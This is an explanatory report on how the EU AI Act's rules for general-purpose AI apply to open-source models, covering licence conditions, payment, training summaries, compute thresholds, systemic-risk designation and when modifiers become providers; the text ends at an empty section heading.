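# Open-source models under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, 2024 to August 2025

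## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models and what it waives for open ones

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns finished products, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. Chapter V has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots, image generators and many other products. Whoever puts such a model on the EU market must document it, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society.

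A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever its licence permits. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The Act exempts providers of open-source models, a narrower group, from three of the duties in Chapter V. To qualify, a model must be under a free and open-source licence, and its weights, architecture information and usage information must all be public. The exemption does not apply if the model counts as one "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

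The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with these rules. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain how it interprets the rules. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

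### Models, systems and providers

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a chat application is a system that runs on a model's weights. A company that supplies both a model and a system has duties for each.

The legal definition of a general-purpose model, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires the model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be usable in many different products. Because this definition has no numerical threshold, the guidelines add a rule of thumb: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model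 that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to be general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that much computation.

Open-source developers can easily confuse the AI Act's exemption for models with its much broader exemption for systems. Article 2(12), which appears on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from the whole Act, except for high-risk systems, prohibited uses and systems with special transparency duties. The exemption for models is in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists these provisions side by side. A group that publishes an open chatbot together with its own model may have no duties for the chatbot but still have some for the model.

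Those duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. If a developer uploads a model to a public repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository's host. When a consortium builds a model, the guidelines usually treat its coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be. A developer outside Europe can avoid being the provider by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider instead.

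### Hobbyists, non-profits and researchers

A model is on the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity", a phrase the Act does not define. Supply free of charge can still be commercial. The guidelines list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, but the European Commission wrote more cautiously in its FAQ that an open-source release "can constitute" placing on the market. The difference matters little for a company that gives a model away to attract customers, but it may determine whether the Act applies at all to a student or a non-profit laboratory.

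The guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product rules, which treats supply as commercial if it takes place in a business-related context. Occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities normally do not count. A non-profit organisation can still be acting commercially, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, what the product is and what the organisation intends. In a footnote that hints at its priorities but sets no rule, the Commission explains that it dropped several small models from its reference examples because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research, and it did not think them typical of what the Act should cover.

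*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide for developers, is more reassuring because it treats non-commercial development as entirely outside the Act. This is correct but incomplete, since it leaves open who counts as non-commercial. A hobbyist who posts one model is probably exempt, but this is less clear for a grant-funded laboratory that releases a new model every few months, perhaps with a company's help.

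Under Article 2(6), the Act does not cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. Both provisions fit poorly with how many laboratories publish. To qualify as open-source, a model needs a licence that lets others use it commercially, and a laboratory that grants such a licence may find it harder to argue that research was the model's only purpose. The laboratory could reply that its own purpose is what counts, regardless of how others later use the weights. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, argues more broadly that the Act often fails to account for how AI research works, despite its exceptions for research and open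 source.

### The duties one by one

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Point (a) requires the provider to draw up a technical file on the model and keep it up to date. The file covers the training and testing process and evaluation results. The Commission's questions and answers on the guidelines add the architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The file is not meant for the public, but the provider must hand it over if the AI Office asks, or if a national authority asks through the AI Office.

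The documentation in point (b) is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and the provider must offer it without waiting for a request. It covers the model's intended tasks, its capabilities and limits, its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. These companies have their own duties under the Act, which they can hardly meet without knowing what the model does. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.

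Point (c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. Providers must find these reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where needed, and respect them. Point (d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training.

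A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before its model reaches the market, under the article reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative is the AI Office's contact in Europe. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

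Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke unwanted behavior. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Separately, they must notify the Commission that they have such a model or are developing one.

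| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Waived | Applies |
| Documentation for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Waived | Applies |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
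| EU representative for non-EU providers, Article 54 | Waived | Applies |
| Systemic-risk duties, Article 55 | Not applicable | Applies |

Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities, has no open-source exception either. An open developer must therefore respond to the AI Office's questions, even though it need not keep the formal technical file.

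### Why these duties and not others

The legislators explained the waiver for open models in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding. They gave two reasons, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 102* page. The first is that open models can contribute to research, innovation and growth in Europe. The second is that a model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public is already highly transparent, so a further duty to document it would add less.

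The second reason supports some of the waivers better than others. It fits the documentation in point (b), because a company that can download a model, read how it is built and follow its instructions already has much of what that documentation would contain. It is a weaker reason to waive the technical file, because the weights do not show how the provider tested the model or how much energy the training took, and an open developer may not publish either. Nor does publishing weights give the AI Office a person to contact, which is what the EU representative provides. The better argument for waiving the representative is probably cost, since a small project in Canada or India might otherwise decide not to offer its model in Europe.

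According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, the benefit covers only components whose suppliers do not charge for them or otherwise make money from them. Sharing a component through an open repository does not in itself count as making money. The Act does not define "open-source". Lawyers noted this gap early on in Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), and it gives the Commission some flexibility in enforcement.

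The copyright and data duties still apply to open models because an open release does little to satisfy them. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The Commission repeats this point in its guidelines. For example, a novelist can download all of a model's weights and still have no practical way to learn whether her books were in the training set. The same recital denies the exemption to models with systemic risk, on the ground that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse their providers from the Act's obligations.

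### What the training summary discloses

Developers of open and closed models use the same template for the training-data summary required by point (d), which the Commission published on 24 July 2025. The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the types and approximate size of the training data. In the second, it names the large public datasets it used and states whether it also used licensed or other private data, data from its own users, or synthetic data generated by another model. If it scraped the web, it also describes its crawlers and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In the third part, the provider explains how it respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

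The form does not require a list of individual works. A newspaper can check whether its website is among the main domains, but it cannot find out from the summary which articles the developer copied. Even this level of detail may be laborious for a volunteer project with poor records. For models that were on the market before August 2025, the guidelines let providers leave out information about past training data if they cannot recover it, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, provided they disclose and justify the gap. They do not have to retrain the model.

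### How the exemption entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, according to European Sources Online. Negotiators from both reached a deal on 9 December 2023.

Much of the late bargaining over the AI Act concerned general-purpose models. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments jointly opposed binding rules for them and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a Paris start-up known for its open-weight models, also lobbied for light rules. Earlier that year, open-source groups, including the code-hosting company GitHub and the model repository Hugging Face, had campaigned for rules that would be workable for open projects. The final text kept binding duties for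 all general-purpose models but exempted open ones from some of them. The timing suggests that the lobbying had some effect, though not how much.

On 26 February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new model, Mistral Large, whose weights it did not publish. Critics, including members of the Parliament, suspected that the case for European open source had served the interests of a large American company. The open-source exemption did not cover Mistral Large, because it requires providers to publish their models' weights. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May.

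### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, left Articles 53 to 55 unchanged.

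Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. A developer could therefore publish new weights under a new name in late 2026 and still have until August 2027, if those weights derive from a model it released before 2 August 2025. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a new release qualifies for the later deadline, since that can depend on training details the developer has not made public.

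Companies that build on general-purpose models can complain to the Commission if they think a provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page, dated 31 July 2026, explains how. A company that builds on an exempt open-source model can complain about a missing training summary, but not about missing documentation, which the provider was not required to give it.

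## What counts as free and open source

The exemption depends on a "free and open-source licence", which the Act does not define. Critics warned that companies could exploit this gap by "open-washing", or advertising a model as open while keeping much of its development secret or restricting its use. In *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), the linguists Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse examined more than 45 systems and found that many supposedly open-source models were open-weight at best. They argued against treating any single feature, such as the licence, as proof of openness.

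*Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, describes the Act's conditions as minimal because they guarantee neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of replicating the model. It cites Meta's Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as supposedly open models with restrictive clauses. The Mistral example looks wrong, since Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the model.

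Section 4.2 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) filled part of the gap. It set conditions on the licence, on payment and on what the provider must publish, and a model has to meet all of them.

### The licence

The European Commission requires the licence to grant the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. Anyone must be able to obtain the model without paying. The provider may verify users' identity for safety or security, but it must not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also require users to credit the developer, or to share modified versions on the same or comparable terms.

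The Commission gives four examples of restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that apply once a user's product passes a certain size, such as a number of monthly users;
- requirements to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The Commission does not name any company here, but the third example closely matches a clause in Meta's Llama licences.

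### Safety restrictions

Some developers publish weights under licences that prohibit certain uses, such as building weapons. Whether these models qualify depends on two paragraphs of the European Commission's guidelines that are hard to reconcile. In paragraph 80, the Commission writes that a licence should allow use "without any restrictions" except those that ensure attribution and sharing on comparable terms. In paragraph 84, it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users.

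Paragraph 84 is best read as adding an exception to paragraph 80, since otherwise it would have no effect. Under that reading, a licence that bans developing biological weapons would easily qualify as free and open source, but one that bans all uses in healthcare probably would not, because it would also stop a hospital from translating its appointment letters. The licence of BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. That ban addresses a real danger but also rules out careful use by a doctor, so BigScience could not be sure that the Commission would find it proportionate.

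Paragraph 84 does not cover restrictions that protect the developer's business. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, barred licensees from using the model's output to improve other large language models. Meta dropped that ban in Llama 3.1.

Safety terms also raise a problem when someone passes the model on. Under paragraph 82, recipients should be able to release modified versions on different terms, even closed ones, subject to the restrictions that paragraph 80 permits. Paragraph 82 does not mention the safety terms of paragraph 84. Read literally, it would let anyone make a small change to a model and republish it without its safety terms, which would make those terms almost useless. The Commission probably did not intend that, but a developer that wants to bind later users has to rely on a generous reading of paragraph 82.

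### Payment

The exemption covers only models that providers give away, and the European Commission considers other charges as well as download fees. A model does not qualify if it is free for academics but companies must pay, or if the provider charges for use above a certain scale. Nor does it qualify if users must buy support, training or maintenance to get access, or if it does not work without a paid service. A model available only on the provider's own platform is also excluded if users must pay for access or see paid advertisements there.

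Software companies also use "dual licensing" to mean offering a program free to everyone on condition that they share their changes, while selling exceptions to customers who want to keep their changes private. The Commission's example concerns licences under which commercial users must pay, so a model that businesses can use free of charge if they share their changes probably still qualifies.

The Commission treats the collection of personal data like payment, with a narrow exception. Recital 103, as reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, lets providers use personal data to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. In the guidelines, the Commission accepts only processing that is strictly limited to the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A download form that checks identities to keep out malicious users may therefore be acceptable, but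 a provider that added the same people to a marketing list would lose its exemption. A provider that used personal data to fix compatibility problems could comply with the recital but not the guidelines. Neither text is binding, but a court would normally give more weight to the recital because it is part of the Act.

The Commission allows providers of open models to sell optional support, extensions and premium versions with advanced features, as long as the model itself remains free and usable without them. A company can therefore publish a model's weights and also charge for running it on its own servers, because customers who do not want to pay can download the model and run it themselves. Transactions between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff, do not count as monetisation.

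### What the provider must publish

The provider must publish the model's parameters, including the weights, along with information on its architecture and use. The European Commission expects this material to be clear and specific enough for others to run, modify and distribute the model. The information on use must cover at least the types of input and output and the model's capabilities and limitations. It should also explain the technical means needed to build the model into an AI system, such as tools and infrastructure.

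The list does not include training data, training code or test results. A provider can keep all of them private and still qualify, although it must publish a summary of its training content, as every provider must.

The requirement to publish information on a model's use reduces the benefit of the exemption. The Act exempts open-source providers from preparing documentation for companies that build on their models, but much of that documentation overlaps with the information on use, so in practice they have to publish it anyway. Exempt providers mainly avoid having to give a separate account of the training data and keep the documentation up to date.

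### Mistral, Llama and OLMo under these conditions

The table applies the Commission's conditions to five releases. The Commission names no models in this part of the guidelines, so the last column is an interpretation of the licences, not an official finding. That column also leaves aside systemic risk, which would remove the exemption regardless of the licence.

| Model | Licence | Decisive terms | Likely result |
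|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base models (Allen Institute for AI) | Apache 2.0 | Grants all four rights, free of charge | Qualifies |
| Mistral Small 3 | Apache 2.0 | Grants all four rights, free of charge | Qualifies |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral Research License | Research and non-commercial use only; businesses need a separate licence | Does not qualify |
| Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 Community License | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Does not qualify |
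| Llama 4 | Llama 4 Community License | Same threshold; no rights for people domiciled in the EU or companies based there | Does not qualify |

The three developers published weights for all five models, along with information on architecture and use, so whether each model qualifies depends on its licence. Mistral chooses a licence for each model, and not all of its models qualify. It published the weights of Mistral Large 2 but allowed only paying customers to use the model commercially, so the model fails both the licence test and the payment test.

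The Commission's current guidelines list user thresholds as disqualifying, regardless of how many companies they affect, and define access and modification as rights of "anyone". Meta could argue only weakly, then, that the threshold in its Llama 3.1 licence is acceptable because it restricts hardly anyone. The clause applies only to companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. Very few companies are that large, and a start-up that grows past the threshold later is unaffected.

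The Llama 4 terms are further from the Commission's conditions, since they deny the model to Europeans based on where they live or do business. This exclusion probably does not prevent Meta from being the provider in Europe. A developer outside the EU can avoid that role by clearly excluding the EU market, but Meta's exclusion does not apply to the end users of products that contain Llama 4. An American company could build the model into an app and offer the app to Europeans. Meta would then remain the provider, without the exemption.

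A developer whose model fails these tests may still publish it in the EU, but must meet the duties that the exemption waives. The three models that fail here were all released before 2 August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### The dispute between Meta and the Open Source Initiative

Meta calls Llama open source. When the company released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the largest version as the first open-source model at the frontier of the field. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that approves software licences, disputes the label. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which *The Verge* saw as a direct challenge to Llama, according to *New OSI definition of open AI challenging Meta's model standards*.

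The Open Source Initiative's definition counts a system as open source only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must publish the parameters and the complete code for training and running the system, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can obtain the parts that are public or for sale. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) reported that Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, said this went further than many "ostensibly Open Source models" do.

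Some open-source advocates thought the definition too weak because it lets developers withhold data that they cannot legally share, such as medical records. They wanted access to all training data so that outsiders could fully reproduce and inspect a system. The Open Source Initiative replied in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. It added that developers do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. Meta, by contrast, objected that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that earlier definitions did not fit the complexity of current models.

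Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on existing models. OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2, was among five that passed, while Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The Open Source Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual AI systems. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a licence that satisfies the Commission, so the model must have failed the definition because data information or code was missing. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a European network that promotes open source in organisations, also lists IBM's Granite, which is under Apache 2.0 too, among the models that do not comply.

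Only part of this dispute matters for the EU exemption. Meta could keep its training data and code private and still meet the Commission's conditions if it removed the user threshold and the EU exclusion and the rest of its licence passed. The Commission is also more lenient on safety restrictions than the Open Source Initiative, which requires that models be usable for any purpose. The Initiative thinks BLOOM would probably meet its definition only with a different licence.

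The Commission is stricter than the Open Source Initiative about money and personal data. The Initiative's definition does not prohibit collecting users' data for marketing, so a model whose download form does this could meet the definition and still lose the exemption. The Commission also requires public information on a model's capabilities and limitations, which the definition does not list.

The two bodies also differ on copyright. The Commission describes free and open-source licensing as a use of copyright to spread a model widely, but whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on that question and accepts other legal means of making the weights free. A developer that gave up all its rights would not fit the Commission's wording well, but the Commission would have little apparent reason to refuse it the exemption.

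The definition may still change. In November 2026, two years after version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative reported in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) on the first of a series of discussions about the definition's future. A new version would not change who qualifies in the EU, because the Commission does not tie its conditions to the definition.

### Reliance on the exemption in practice

Developers rarely mention the AI Act where they publish their models. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for references to it on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. They covered public repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. Their data included more than 4.2 million repository cards (description pages for models, datasets and applications), a million discussions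 and over 70 million commits (records of changes).

After removing false matches, the researchers had 1,567 records that mentioned the Act, of which 1,394 were cards (0.033% of all cards). In 1,129 of these cards, the owner made a statement, usually brief, about compliance or responsibility. Only nine cards contained a claim that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner gave as the reason that the model had used less than 10^23 FLOP, mistaking the Commission's rule of thumb for a threshold in the Act.

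Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that part of the silence comes from publishers who rely on the open-source exemption. They did not test this, and they doubt that all of these publishers qualify, since uploading a model to Hugging Face is not enough. Earlier research they cite found that only 37.8% of models on the platform declared a machine-readable licence. Some of the others may have a licence in a separate file, but a model with no licence at all fails the Commission's first test.

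The low count is weak evidence of how many providers rely on the exemption or break the rules. Many of the three million models on the platform are probably too small or narrow to count as general-purpose, or are light modifications whose makers have no obligations under these rules. Providers that qualify for the exemption don't have to announce it. It would be better to check whether providers of large open models have published their training summaries, which a search for the Act's name could easily miss.

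The AI Office has done little to settle the borderline cases. In its 2026 answers to frequent questions, the European Commission repeats the conditions for open-source models and refers readers to the guidelines, but does not explain which safety restrictions are proportionate or whether any particular licence qualifies. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It may therefore resolve doubts about a licence in private, so a small developer looking for a safe licence to copy might never learn the outcome.

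## Compute thresholds and how an open model loses the exemption

A developer whose licence meets every condition can still lose the exemption if training the model took too much computation. The Commission normally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, so the duties in Chapter V apply. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the open-source exemption no longer applies. The exemption therefore matters mainly to models whose training compute lies between those two figures.

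### The lower threshold

A recital of the Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general-purpose. The European Commission preferred compute for its rule of thumb because compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so one number reflects both.

In its April 2025 draft, the Commission proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. It raised the figure when it dropped the small research models from its reference examples. The eight models it used instead have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A small open model with one billion parameters, trained on three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft would have covered it, but the final guidelines normally do not.

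The new threshold of 10^23 FLOP matches the recital only loosely. The smallest of the eight models is above the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while the largest is below it. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

### Estimating training compute

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. The first works from the model's design and suits large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token:

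C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips reached.

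Providers may use any method to estimate compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and they document their assumptions. This margin does not change the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have taken as much as 1.17 × 10^25, and the Commission does not explain how a provider should treat a range that includes the threshold. It does expect providers with estimates below the threshold to keep monitoring their use of compute.

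The table applies these formulas to three open-weight models, using figures that their developers published.

| Model | Developer's figures | Calculation | Estimate in FLOP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |
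| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips | (7.56 × 10^9 chip-seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 | 3.7 × 10^24 | Below 10^25 |

The hardware method also puts Llama well above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%, which gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Its 671 billion parameters are divided into many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them, which together have about 37 billion parameters. The other parameters add almost nothing to the compute for that token. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and place the model above the threshold, while counting only the active parameters keeps it below. The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers that formula only for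 dense models and does not mention mixture-of-experts. Its more general method is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, which means counting only the active parameters.

The figure for gpt-oss-120b is less certain because OpenAI did not publish the utilisation. The table uses the 50% that the Commission assumed in its H100 example. At that rate, the model's 5.1 billion active parameters would have processed about 120 trillion tokens, far more than Meta or DeepSeek reported, so the real rate was probably lower. Even at 100%, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. The chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but OpenAI would still have needed to sustain 67% utilisation to cross the threshold, which is unusual in large training runs.

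An estimate based on chip hours may still omit some compute that counts toward the 10^25 threshold. For that threshold, the Commission counts nearly all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the weights. OpenAI has not said how much synthetic data went into gpt-oss-120b or whether the 2.1 million hours include generating it.

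Compute used for safety testing, failed experiments or generating publicly accessible synthetic data does not count toward either threshold. The Commission also excludes the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. This exclusion favours open releases from companies with stronger private models. Such a company can pass on much of what a model trained with far more compute has learned, and only the compute used to produce the outputs and train the smaller model counts.

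### Notification and the right to object

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. The developer of an open model may therefore have to notify the Commission months before it publishes any weights. It must report the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If it fails to notify, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider.

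A model can also cross the threshold after release, because the provider's later training counts toward the total. A provider that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train the first version and 2.5 × 10^24 to improve it would lose the exemption when the total passed 10^25.

In its notification, the provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The systemic-risk duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when it notifies the provider, and a model that meets the other conditions for the open-source exemption should then regain it.

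A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk for another reason. In paragraph 40 of the guidelines, the Commission rejects safety measures as such a reason, whether the provider has already taken them or only plans to. A developer therefore cannot keep the exemption by arguing that it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission's position is easy to defend for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to comply with those requests.

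A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which could help Meta. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and has until August 2027 to comply. If that deadline also covers notification, as it probably does, Meta could compare a three-year-old model with the newest ones. The model's licence would still rule out the exemption, but Meta might avoid the systemic-risk duties.

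### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset and the number of registered users, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and its use of tools can be decisive.

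User numbers are a poor measure of an open model's reach because people can download the weights or run copies on their own servers without registering with the developer. The Commission would have to rely more on capabilities when assessing such models.

Once a provider is notified of its model's designation, it must meet the systemic-risk duties and the duties from which its open-source model had been exempt. After six months it can ask the European Commission to reassess the model, and it can ask again six months after each refusal, but it must give new reasons each time. The Commission describes no such review for models classified because of their compute, so a provider that notified the Commission when its model was among the most advanced has no obvious way to have the classification removed once newer models overtake it.

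The Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025, but alerts from the panel became possible much later. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), a press release about the start of enforcement in August 2026, mentions that the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

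Many people download open models to modify them, but the Act does not say when a downstream modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission considers a modifier a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. Pinsent Masons reported that the April 2025 draft had instead set a fixed threshold for models with systemic risk, at a third of 10^25 FLOP.

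Ordinary further training uses about as much compute per token as the original training, so using a third of the original compute takes about a third of the original tokens, or roughly five trillion for either Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3. A company that adapts one of these models to its customer-service records will use a tiny fraction of that, and the Commission accepts that few modifiers currently exceed the threshold.

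If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the fallback threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for one without. The lower fallback is strict for large models. A third of DeepSeek-V3's compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than thirty times the lower fallback. The open-source exemption makes a modifier more likely to need the fallback, because it frees the original developer from documenting training compute. A modifier can count the parameters in the published weights but may have only the rough data size in the public training summary to estimate the number of tokens.

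A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. Otherwise, a modifier that publishes its version on qualifying open-source terms should be able to claim the exemption.

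The rules are less clear for merged models. Developers can blend the weights of two related models with very little computation, but the Commission counts the compute used to train both towards the merged model's total. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one of 1.2 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission does not say whether the second model's compute also counts as part of the modification under the one-third rule. If it does, a small company could become the provider of a model with systemic risk by merging two models on one server in an afternoon.

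Lawyers have objected that a small fine-tune can materially change a model's capabilities, and DeepSeek's R1 supports that objection. DeepSeek reports that it used about 147,000 chip hours to turn the base model of DeepSeek-V3 into R1, which is much better at mathematics and programming. That is about 5% of the 2.8 million chip hours it had reported for V3. DeepSeek was already the provider, but another company doing the same work would have stayed far below the one-third threshold.

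The guidelines give the Commission some discretion, because the one-third threshold is only an indication of whether a modification changes the model significantly, which is the underlying test. In its shorter Q&A on the guidelines, however, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with exceeding one third. A modifier that relied on that answer would have good reason to complain if the Commission later applied the broader test. This discrepancy matters most for open models, since the original developer cannot supervise what others do with its weights.

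### The dispute over the upper threshold

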